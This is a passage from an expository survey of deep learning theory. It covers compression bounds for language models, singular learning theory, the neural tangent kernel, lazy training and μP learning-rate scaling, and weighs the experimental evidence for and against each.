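Compression gives another kind of bound. If the trained model can be written in C bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, then C ln 2 + ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2N/δ) in the first formula. For a small dataset of 50,000 examples, a gap of 0.1 allows only about 1,440 bits. A language model with seventy billion parameters at two bits each takes 140 billion bits, and with two trillion tokens the formula gives a gap of 0.16, if we pretend that the tokens are independent.

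Tokens in a text are not independent, so Sanae Lotfi and colleagues at first counted whole documents as examples. In 2023 they proved that a language model with 124 million parameters, trained in a highly compressible form, has an average loss on new text of at most 12.1 bits per token. This bound is non-vacuous, since guessing uniformly from the model's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.6 bits, but a model with a loss of 12.1 bits would write gibberish. In 2024 they found a way to handle dependent tokens and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, after compressing its weights.

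The 2024 result concerns the compressed model's average error in predicting the next token, given contexts like those in its training text. It is evidence that such a model has learned regularities instead of memorizing its data. It does not apply to conversations unlike that text, and it does not rule out rare failures. A model with an average error of 1% could still fail every time on one input in a thousand, and alignment researchers often worry about such failures.

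One bound in this family also led to a better training method. Pierre Foret and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, a network's test loss is at most the highest training loss at any weights within a distance ρ of its own, plus a term that depends on the size of the weights. They therefore proposed minimizing that highest loss, and called the method sharpness-aware minimization. Each step moves a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary training step. On ImageNet, the method cut the error of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%.

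Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion argued in 2022 that the generalization bound used to motivate sharpness-aware minimization does not fully explain why the method works. The bound's proof relies on random changes to the weights, while the method needs the change that most increases the loss. The benefit also depends on finding that change separately for small groups of examples, which the bound does not account for. The bound therefore justified a hypothesis about how to train, but the evidence for that hypothesis came from experiments.

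Sharpness is also an awkward measure of a network's simplicity. If we double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve those out of it, the network computes the same function, but the curvature of its loss changes. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that this kind of rescaling can make a network arbitrarily sharp without changing its outputs.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe built a theory around this kind of redundancy. Classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different functions. A model is singular if it violates this assumption or a closely related condition on its curvature. In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Daniel Murfet explains that any setting of a neural network's weights can be changed in some directions without changing the network's behavior. Rescaling a ReLU unit is one of the less interesting examples.

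Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning, which does not search for a single best set of weights. It starts from a prior distribution φ(w) over all weights w and multiplies it by e^(−mLₘ(w)), where Lₘ(w) is the average loss on m examples. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior, which shows how much probability each region of weights has after the data. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total before rescaling, so regions with low free energy dominate. Watanabe's formula is

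F ≈ m·Lₘ(w\*) + λ ln m,

where w\* is the best point in the region and λ is the learning coefficient. The formula omits terms that grow more slowly than ln m.

The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε approaches zero. This volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For one weight θ with loss θ², those weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = ½. With loss θ⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ = ¼. Adding a second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves λ unchanged. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, while in a singular model it can be far smaller.

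Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 higher than solution B, but a learning coefficient 10 lower. A has the lower free energy as long as 0.001m is less than 10 ln m, which holds up to about 117,000 examples. Beyond that, the posterior moves to B. Bayesian learning thus starts with a simpler solution and switches to a more accurate one when there is enough data to justify it. Foré notes that the theory also gives an expected excess loss on new data of about λ/m when m is large. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, this loss would be 10 if λ had its classical value of d/2, but 0.01 if λ were 500.

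Hoogland argued in a 2023 essay that singular learning theory is the most likely route to a theory of deep learning. Hoogland now directs Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. The essay rejects uniform convergence because it measures a whole class of models, while the explanation for generalization lies in the structure of individual ones. It also calls PAC-Bayes, compression and sharpness oversold, and says that theorists compete over bounds that yield little insight. Singular learning theory, by contrast, connects the local geometry around a particular model to its large-scale behavior. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland's longer case for the theory, adds that models with more parameters than data points are not really overparameterized, because so many of the parameters are redundant.

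Readers were not persuaded that singular learning theory deserved this position. Ege Erdil asked for predictions made before the observations. Another commenter, interstice, wrote that any such theory should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that this one had not done so. Hoogland agreed that the essay had not yet presented enough evidence.

The first of two gaps between the theory and a trained network is that engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which follows one path through the weights and computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, openly treats Bayesian learning as an idealized substitute for this process and proposes to test its predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. Bayesian learning is therefore an idealization in Norton's sense.

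The other gap would remain even if gradient descent were perfectly Bayesian. According to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the theorem is that points with low learning coefficients dominate the posterior as data grow without limit. That explains why learning favors some functions over others that also fit the data, but not why the favored functions tend to predict correctly on photographs or language. A singular model designed with a great deal of redundancy around useless functions would generalize badly from any realistic amount of data.

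### Learning coefficients in trained transformers

Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced a practical estimator of λ in 2023. It takes a random walk around the trained weights, favouring low loss, and measures the average rise in loss. Multiplying this rise by m/ln m gives the estimate. They checked the estimates against the known exact values for networks without activation functions, with up to 100 million parameters.

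Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator in 2024 to a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters as it learned to predict text. They divided its training into five stages at points where the estimate levelled off. In the first two, the model learned common pairs of tokens and then longer phrases. It next formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The estimate rose in most stages but dipped while the previous-token heads formed, even as the loss kept falling. The loss curve alone hardly shows these stages, so the estimate added information. But the researchers used the estimate to place the boundaries and then looked for what had changed, which is weaker evidence than predicting a change in advance.

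A refined version of the coefficient varies only some of a model's weights, or measures the loss on only one kind of text. In AXRP's *38.2* (2024), Hoogland discusses how researchers used this version to discover a new circuit (a group of components that work together) in a small language model. This is better evidence, because they could then examine the mechanism they had found by other means.

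*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tested the estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models. The estimates closely tracked how far the models could be compressed, in some cases linearly. This links the learning coefficient to the description length in compression bounds, a prediction the experiment could have contradicted.

None of these studies can compare a transformer's estimate with the true value, because exact calculations exist only for much simpler models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves upper bounds for larger networks, but these can be loose. In one family where the true value is known to be 3d²/8 for even d, the bound is d²/2, which is a third too high.

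### Whether the leading terms dominate

Watanabe's formula keeps two terms and drops the rest, which is safe only when the number of examples, m, is large enough. This is a serious restriction because ln m grows slowly, from about 14 for a million examples to only 28 for a trillion. If two solutions have equal loss, their coefficients on ln m differ by 10, and the omitted terms differ by 1,000 in the other direction, the formula gives the wrong ranking until ln m passes 100, far beyond any possible dataset.

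In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* (2026), Chan became more hopeful about work on infinite-width limits but still regarded the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter as damning for the older approaches. In the comments, one reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why overparameterized networks generalize. A defender of the theory replied that it had not, but that it provides a framework in which very large models need not generalize poorly. The defender expected that the Bayesian picture would eventually turn out to describe gradient descent fairly well.

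A critic objected that the theory deals with unlimited data, the opposite of a network with more parameters than examples. The defender answered that much of its mathematics concerns the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the loss on all possible data, and that physicists routinely use expansions like Watanabe's outside their strict limits. Only experiments can show where such an expansion works. The critic thought calculation could also settle some cases, and guessed that networks usually start to generalize correctly well before the expansion's leading terms outweigh the others. The critic was only weakly confident in this guess for typical networks but strongly confident for extremely wide ones, and challenged the defender to make the opposite guess.

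Dmitry Vaintrob worked out one such case in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. The network has one input x and 128 hidden units that apply tanh, an S-shaped activation function, for a total of 256 weights. The inputs follow a bell curve, and the network's task is to output zero for all of them. Any function it computes is a sum of standard wave-like components, called Hermite modes, and the loss is the sum of their squared sizes. For typical weights, the squared size of the k-th mode shrinks roughly like e^(−π√k), and only odd k occur.

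With m examples, differences in loss much smaller than 1/m are undetectable. Ignoring constants, a million examples reveal only the ten modes up to k = 19. Each detectable mode adds at most about ½ to the measured coefficient, so the measurement cannot be much above 5. Vaintrob took the limiting value to be 64, which would require 128 detectable modes and, by this count, more than 10^21 examples. A sampling experiment agreed with this slow growth in the measured coefficient, though Vaintrob warns that such sampling is unreliable.

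Watanabe and a commenter on the post later pointed out that 64 was wrong and the true limit much lower. Vaintrob accepted this but maintained that the basic problem remains. A formula that Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005 puts the limit at about 5.7 for 128 units. Twelve visible modes could account for that, and by the same rough count they appear at a few million examples. That figure is only a minimum, and the limit may well set in much later, but the example no longer shows that the theory needs an astronomical amount of data for this network.

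According to Vaintrob, the estimates made in transformers measure how much room there is around a solution at a given amount of data, which matters for Bayesian generalization whether or not a singularity creates that room. If that is right, researchers can keep using the estimates to find stages and circuits, but success in doing so is not evidence that Watanabe's limit describes a transformer.

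## The neural tangent kernel

Watanabe's formula describes how a model learns as the amount of data goes to infinity. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) instead comes from keeping the data fixed and letting the network's width go to infinity. Theorists can solve training exactly in this limit, but not for the networks engineers use.

### Wide networks before training

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units,

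f(x) = (1/√n) · [ a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x) ],

and draw every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bracket adds up n independent random terms, so its typical size is √n, and the factor 1/√n keeps the output at an ordinary size however wide the layer is. As n grows, the central limit theorem gives the Gaussian process of Neal's theorem, in which the covariance between the outputs for two inputs x and x′ is the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over random w. Groups led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews extended the result to deep networks in 2018, where each layer's covariance follows from that of the layer below.

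Neal's theorem concerns random networks and implies less about trained ones than people sometimes assume. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that if only the last layer is trained, the trained network is a random draw from the Gaussian process conditioned on fitting the data. If all layers are trained, the outputs still follow a Gaussian process in the infinite-width limit, but generally not one that comes from conditioning any probabilistic model on the data. This difference matters for arguments, including some about AI systems' goals, that treat a trained network as a random network that happens to fit its data.

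### How small changes in the weights add up

Suppose gradient descent takes a small step on one training example, with input xᵢ, label yᵢ and loss ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Every weight moves a little, so the output for any other input x changes too, by about

−η · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · Θ(x, xᵢ).

To get Θ(x, x′), take the derivative of the output with respect to each weight at x, multiply it by the same derivative at x′, and add up the products over all the weights. This sum is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a correction at one input carries over to another. For the network above,

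Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [ σ(wⱼ·x)σ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x′)(x·x′) ],

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The first product comes from the output weights a and the second from the input weights w.

Every network has a neural tangent kernel at every moment of training. As noted in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this kernel is usually hard to work with because it sums over all the parameters, depends on the random initialization and changes as the weights move. Infinite width removes these difficulties. The formula is an average over n independent units, so by the law of large numbers it tends to a value that does not depend on the random initialization as n grows.

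The kernel also stays fixed during training. With n = 10,000 units, changing one output weight by 1 changes the output by about 1/√n = 0.01. If every output weight moves by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the error, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to fit a typical label. But the weights started at a size of about 1, so they have changed by only 1%, and the terms in the kernel have changed about as little. With a million units, each weight needs to move by only 0.1% to change the output by 1.

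Since the derivatives hardly change, the network behaves like its linearization,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights. This function can be a complicated curve in x, but it is a straight line in the weights, so training becomes a solvable linear problem. Suppose there are two training examples, and the kernel is 1 between each example and itself and 0.5 between the two. The sum of the two errors then shrinks at a rate of 1.5 and their difference at a rate of 0.5. By the time the sum has fallen to 5% of its initial value, the difference is still at 37%. The network quickly learns to give similar inputs the same label, and only slowly learns to tell them apart.

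If the output starts at zero and training continues to the end, the prediction is

f(x) = c₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + c_NΘ(x, x_N),

with the numbers c chosen to fit all N training examples exactly. Statisticians call this method kernel regression, and they knew it long before deep learning.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved both steps for networks of any depth with a smooth activation function. Their theorem takes the width of each layer to infinity in turn, covers a fixed training time, and gives no convergence rate. Lee and colleagues proved a rate: below a certain learning rate, a network of large enough width n stays within a distance proportional to 1/√n of its linearization.

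They also measured the effect by training ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the kernel fell almost like 1/n as the width n grew, faster than the theorem guarantees. They reported excellent agreement between networks and their linearizations at practical widths, across several architectures. But the kernel measurement used only 128 examples, and the amount of training data turned out to matter a great deal.

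### Lazy training without great width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is only one way to produce this behavior, which they named lazy training. What matters is how much a model's derivatives change on the way to fitting the data. Their criterion for a squared loss is that

(distance from the target) × (second derivative) ÷ (first derivative)²

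is much less than 1 at the start.

A model with a single weight can meet the laziness criterion. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), with w = 1 at the start and a target output of 1. For α = 1, the criterion equals 0.5. The weight has to rise to 1.41 to reach the target, which increases the slope of f by 41%. For α = 100, the criterion equals 0.005. The weight only has to rise to 1.005, which increases the slope by 0.5%, so the model is practically linear. Multiplying the output by a large number makes almost any model lazy, provided its output starts near zero.

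The factor 1/√n has the same effect in a wide network, because it makes the output large compared with what each unit has to contribute. A factor of 1/n does not have this effect, so it leads to the other infinite-width limit, in which features change during training.

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether lazy networks perform well. On data labelled by a three-unit network, wide networks generalized poorly with the 1/√n factor and well with the 1/n factor. They also trained VGG-11, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, using eight times the usual number of channels (a convolutional network's equivalent of units). Ordinary training gave 89.7% test accuracy. With the output multiplied by ten million, which made the network lazy, accuracy was only 61.7%.

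That comparison makes lazy training look more harmful than it is. The lazy network got only 61.0% of its training images right, so it had not finished fitting them. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to learning rates that vary widely between directions, far more than the 1.5 and 0.5 in the two-example case. Other linear methods that learn no features had reached 82% to 84% accuracy.

### The widths that the proofs require

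*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that a wide enough, fully trained ReLU network gives nearly the same prediction as kernel regression. It also gives a width sufficient to bring the kernel before training close to its infinite-width limit. Halving the permitted error multiplies this width by 16, and doubling the depth multiplies it by at least 64.

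In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) gives a full convergence proof, with explicit numbers, for a network with one hidden layer, verified by the proof checker Lean. The difficult step is avoiding circular reasoning. The kernel stays fixed if the weights move little, the weights move little if the error falls fast, and the error falls fast if the kernel stays fixed. The proof avoids this by considering the first moment at which the kernel would have drifted too far. Until then the error falls exponentially, which limits how far the weights can have moved. If the network is wide enough, that distance is too short to cause the drift, so the kernel never drifts too far.

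The theorem requires a width of about 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion units for 16 training examples and about 10 to 55 quadrillion for 32. *Pre-Strings Lectures* puts the parameter counts of the strongest current networks in the trillions, so no existing model has as many parameters as the theorem requires units. Nearly all of that width is needed to keep the kernel fixed during training. Bringing the kernel close to its limit at the start of training takes only about 200 million units for 16 examples.

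These widths are sufficient for lazy training, but Lee and colleagues' measurements suggest that real networks may become lazy at much smaller widths. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether ordinary networks are in the kernel regime.

Two networks of equal width can also differ greatly in how well the limit describes them, depending on their depth and initial weights. In 2022 Mariia Seleznova and Gitta Kutyniok studied fully connected ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. If the initial weights are small, the kernel stays close to its expected value and can remain constant during training. Engineers normally use larger initial weights, which keep signals from fading as they pass through the layers. At that scale, the kernel's variation between random initializations grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. Earlier theorists had concluded that the kernel's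 solution stops depending on the data as an infinitely wide network becomes very deep, but St-Arnaud disputes this in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025).

### Infinitely wide networks on photographs

Because the limiting kernel has a formula, researchers can test how well an infinitely wide network performs. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to do this for convolutional networks. They compared the kernels with trained networks of 1,024 channels on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or other techniques that have no kernel counterpart. Some of the networks ended with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly.

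| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reached 77.43%, about six points below the best network and ten points above earlier methods with a fixed kernel. This was a success for a theory with so few adjustable parts. The theory also captured the benefit of pooling.

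The kernels did much worse at reproducing the benefit of depth. From 3 layers to 21, the plain network gained more than 15 points, while its kernel gained nothing. The kernel was ahead of the shallowest networks but more than 11 points behind the deepest plain one. This failure is more serious than the six-point gap, because a theory of deep learning should explain why depth helps.

Arora and colleagues infer that finite width has benefits. Their inference does not refute the Discretization Hypothesis, because they compare finite networks only with the infinite limit that has the 1/√n factor.

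### How much data the kernels need

A gap between a network and its kernel at one dataset size may close at another. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2022) therefore measured how fast the error falls as the dataset grows. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of computer-generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. They compared a convolutional network with its own kernel at the start of training and with the infinite-width kernel. All three used the 1/√n scaling and the same optimizer, so that they would coincide at infinite width.

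The error fell as N^(−0.307) for the network, N^(−0.213) for the infinite-width kernel and N^(−0.185) for the network's initial kernel, where N is the number of training examples. To halve its error, the network needs about 10 times as much data, the infinite-width kernel 26 times and the initial kernel 42 times. To cut it tenfold, the network needs about 1,800 times as much data and the infinite-width kernel almost 50,000 times. A forecast based on either kernel would therefore far overestimate how much data the network needs, and the overestimate would grow as the target error fell.

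A theorem by Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues helps explain the difference. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, kernels of this type need roughly d^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, even if the polynomial depends on a single direction. With 100 dimensions and degree 3, that is about a million examples. A network whose weights move during training can align them with that direction and then needs far fewer examples. Simon and colleagues count overestimating how much data networks need among the main failings of linearized models.

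Vyas and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the set-up. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, and a tenfold lower learning rate gave 0.262, all better than the kernel's 0.213. In another experiment, networks learned from 1,000 images to tell whether the digit in a house number was odd or even. As the width grew to 4,096 channels, accuracy first rose and then fell towards that of the infinite-width kernel, the limit that the theorem predicts.

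The equivalence between network and kernel applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples. Vyas and colleagues note that the reverse is true of almost all practical networks. This width requirement also explains why Lee and colleagues found such good agreement when training on 128 digits.

The kernel of a real network also keeps changing. When Vyas and colleagues trained on 64,000 images, the network and its initial kernel behaved alike for only about 140 batches, or half a pass through the data. After that, the kernel improved steadily on a logarithmic scale until the network had nearly fitted its training images. This is compatible with earlier studies, which reported that the kernel changes quickly for a few passes and then slows down, because steady progress on a logarithmic scale looks like slowing down on a linear one.

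A kernel extracted at the end of training matched the network's accuracy when refitted to the same images. But a kernel extracted after training on 16,000 images and then kept fixed had an exponent of only 0.103. So kernel regression can describe the finished network, but the NTK limit leaves out how training produced that kernel, which is most of what needs explaining.

### Promised gains at practical widths

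If practical networks were close to the kernel regime, engineers could train them faster, get reliable estimates of their uncertainty and keep them from forgetting old tasks. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested all three predictions.

Natural gradient descent, which takes the curvature of the problem into account, is meant to speed up training. Guodong Zhang, James Martens and Roger Grosse had proved that it converges quickly if the kernel can distinguish all the training examples and the network's derivatives stay stable near initialization. Wenger and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and 16 training examples met the first condition at about 500 units but still failed the second at ten million. A practical network trained on 400 photographs missed the second condition by many orders of magnitude.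 The proof therefore doesn't guarantee fast convergence for these networks, but these results don't show that the method is slow, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The uncertainty test used contextual bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. A good program mostly picks actions with a high predicted reward but sometimes explores uncertain ones. One algorithm sets the amount of exploration with a formula from NTK theory. In practice the formula gave such large values that the program explored almost all the time, and it often did no better than choosing at random. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A well-chosen constant worked best, and the algorithm's inventors had used a constant in their own experiments.

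Small networks with one hidden layer forgot less of earlier tasks as they got wider, and their weights moved less, as the theory predicts. Deeper image classifiers seemed to follow the same pattern when training was short, but the wider ones had learned each task less well, so they had less to forget. When Wenger and colleagues trained the classifiers fully on every task, extra width no longer reduced forgetting, and the weights still moved a long way.

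### Whether kernel models can learn features

Most of these failures occur because networks in the NTK limit don't learn features. In an ordinary image classifier, hidden units come to respond to curves, textures or wheels, and engineers can reuse them for new tasks. In the NTK limit, each unit's response barely changes during training, so a unit that detects cars afterward must have already detected them at random initialization, which is extremely unlikely. Simon and colleagues conclude that this limit is probably the wrong one to study.

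Alignment researchers have debated how far this argument applies. One objection is that a feature may be a direction across many units instead of a single unit, so small coordinated changes could matter. The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If each of n units changes by 1/√n, the changes form a vector of length √(n × 1/n) = 1. Random activations, measured along any fixed direction, also have a typical size of about 1, so the representation moves noticeably along the direction of the change. Jacot and colleagues similarly note that the change in each activation shrinks with width, but the collective change is significant and allows the lower layers to learn. St-Arnaud also challenges the conclusion that hidden activations do not vary in the limit.

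But this movement doesn't help with a new task, because the kernel has not changed, and the kernel determines what the network learns next. If an infinitely wide network learns task A and then task B, its final predictions are its predictions for A plus a correction that fits B's examples, and the correction uses the same measure of similarity between inputs as before. If the answers to B are those to A with the sign reversed, having learned A is a handicap, whereas a network that had learned useful features from A could learn B easily. The argument seems decisive for the exact limit, but it doesn't apply to a finite network whose kernel changes, like the ones that Vyas and colleagues measured.

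### Uses of the kernel

The kernel is a better guide to which tasks are hard than to how well a network will do on them. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, gave CIFAR-10 images new labels based on the kernel's eigenfunctions. Kernel regression learns each of these patterns at a single rate, like the sum and the difference in the two-example case. When the labels came from slower-learned patterns, accuracy fell for linearized models, as it had to, and for ordinary networks too. The one network whose training they measured in detail also took longer to fit the slower patterns, and its weights moved further.

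On these tasks, the linearized models were more accurate than the networks. On another family of tasks, in which a flat boundary separates two classes, the networks were much more accurate. For both families, the kernel predicted the order of difficulty but not the size of the gap. Both families were artificial, so the ranking may be less reliable for natural tasks.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists architecture search among the kernel's applications. Arora and colleagues had suggested computing kernels on just 2,000 images and choosing the architecture whose kernel performs best. In their own results, this method correctly favoured pooling, but among the plain networks it favoured 6 layers, which scored 64.11% when trained, over 21 layers, which scored 75.57%.

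The theory gave clearer help with input encodings. Networks that represent a picture as a function from a point's coordinates to its color tend to produce blurred results. In 2020 Matthew Tancik and colleagues used the NTK to explain the blur as a result of networks learning fine detail extremely slowly from raw coordinates. They replaced the raw coordinates with sines and cosines of them at several frequencies, which changes the kernel so that networks learn detail faster, and the resulting images were visibly sharp.

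Data attribution, the task of identifying which training examples are responsible for a given output, also uses linearization. In kernel regression, the prediction is a sum with one term for each training example, so it shows each example's contribution directly. Sung Min Park and colleagues built on this in 2023 with TRAK, which linearizes a network around its trained weights and compresses the derivatives to make the calculation feasible. Researchers can test such attributions by retraining without the examples in question and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

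Linearization may be most useful for alignment in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, because developers do much of their work on a model's behavior at this stage. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often followed the kernel's predictions when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland (2025) used a related analysis to trace how training on one answer changes the probabilities a model gives to others.

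The infinite-width theorems do not imply that fine-tuning a pretrained model is nearly linear, because they assume random starting weights. A pretrained model's kernel already contains the features it learned from its training text, so a linear correction can be enough. Chizat and colleagues give a criterion that fits this case better, under which fine-tuning is nearly linear if the model starts close to its target and its derivatives change little on the way there. Fine-tuning that runs longer or aims for a larger change could break that condition, so researchers need to measure how much the kernel changes before they rely on the linear analysis.

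## Infinite-width limits with feature learning and the μP scaling rules

Dividing a network's output by √n, where n is the width, leads to the NTK limit, in which the network's features stay fixed during training. Dividing by n instead leads to an infinite-width limit in which the features change. Theorists used this second limit to derive rules for choosing a large model's learning rate from experiments on a small one, and several language model developers have adopted the rules. Later measurements contradicted part of the reasoning behind them.

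### Dividing the output by n

Take the network with one hidden layer again, now written as

f(x) = (1/n) · [ a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x) ].

With random weights of size about 1, the output now starts at about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. Suppose every output weight then moves by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the error. This changes the output by only 0.01, compared with 1 under the factor 1/√n. To fit a label of 1, the weights have to move by about 1, which is as large as their starting values, however wide the network is. Moving them that far requires a learning rate that grows in proportion to n, because every derivative now contains the factor 1/n.

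The gradient for one unit depends on the other units only through the network's output, which is an average over all of them. As n grows, the random fluctuations in that average disappear. Theorists can then replace the list of units with a distribution over values of a and w, and training moves this distribution along a predictable path. Physicists call this kind of simplification a mean-field theory. Four groups worked it out for neural networks around 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

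The difference also appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1/n, the 200 weight vectors grew and gathered around the smaller network's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30/n, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

For a few years, the mean-field theory covered only networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They described a broad family of ways to scale a network with width, using two exponents for each layer, one for its multiplier and one for its initial weights, and a single exponent for the learning rate of the whole network. They proved that if training neither diverges nor stays stuck at its starting point, the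 infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The usual way of initializing networks leads to a kernel. Among the scalings that allow feature learning, they recommended the one that lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging, and named it the maximal update parametrization, or μP.

Yang and Hu also computed the μP limit for two tasks, learning word vectors from text and recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. The infinite network did better than both the kernel methods and finite networks. The Discretization Hypothesis predicts this result, whereas on CIFAR-10 finite networks had beaten their NTK limits. Two small tasks cannot settle the hypothesis, but they suggest that the NTK's failures came from the choice of limit and not from infinite width itself.

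*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. It also shows that pretraining is useless in the limits without feature learning, even with these optimizers. All current language models depend on pretraining, so those limits leave out something essential about them.

### The learning-rate rule for one layer

The central μP rule for language models follows from simple arithmetic. Consider one unit in a hidden layer. It receives C numbers x₁, …, x_C from the layer below, each of size about 1, and computes

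y = w₁x₁ + … + w_C x_C.

At initialization, the weights are random with a typical size of 1/√C. The C terms have random signs, so their sum has a typical size of √C × 1/√C = 1 at any width.

The derivative of y with respect to wᵢ is xᵢ, so a training step on this example moves each weight in the direction of the sign of xᵢ if y has to rise, and in the opposite direction if y has to fall. Adam, the most widely used family of optimizers for language models, moves each weight by about the learning rate η, regardless of the size of its gradient. Each of the C terms therefore changes by about η in the same direction, and y changes by about ηC.

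With C = 1,000 and η = 0.001, y changes by about 1 per step. If the layer becomes 16 times as wide, the same learning rate changes y by about 16 per step, which would destabilize training. Dividing η by 16 restores the change to about 1. **When the width grows m times, μP divides Adam's learning rate for the hidden layers by m**.

This result depends on alignment, which is how closely the weight update matches the inputs that later pass through the weights. If the update were unrelated to x, the C changes would have random signs and add up to only η√C. The correct rule would then be to divide by √m, or by 4 instead of 16.

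The embedding and output layers need different rules. The embedding layer turns each token into a vector by looking up one entry in a table. It does not sum over the width, so its learning rate stays constant as the width n grows. The initial output weights shrink like 1/n, as in the mean-field limit.

Nothing so far proves that the best learning rate stays the same across widths. The rules keep the size of each layer's changes constant, and researchers hope the best learning rate then stays constant too. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, call this step a heuristic without guarantees. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, which presents the method to a wider audience, links it to the theorem that μP is the only choice with maximal feature learning in the infinite-width limit.

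### Tuning a large model through a small one

Training wastes computation if the learning rate is too low and becomes unstable if it is too high. Developers can try dozens of values on a small model, but each attempt on a large one may take as much computation as the final training run. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu et al., 2022) therefore proposed tuning a small model under μP and copying the settings to the large one.

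In transformers of different widths trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell with width under the standard scaling and stayed nearly constant under μP. Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP)* describes tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The larger model beat the published scores for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining. Settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, came from a 13-million-parameter model, and tuning took as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once.

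The scores alone are weak evidence for the theory, because two training runs can differ in more than their learning rates. The comparison across widths is much better evidence, because the theory gave an exponent in advance and the best learning rate could easily have shifted with width.

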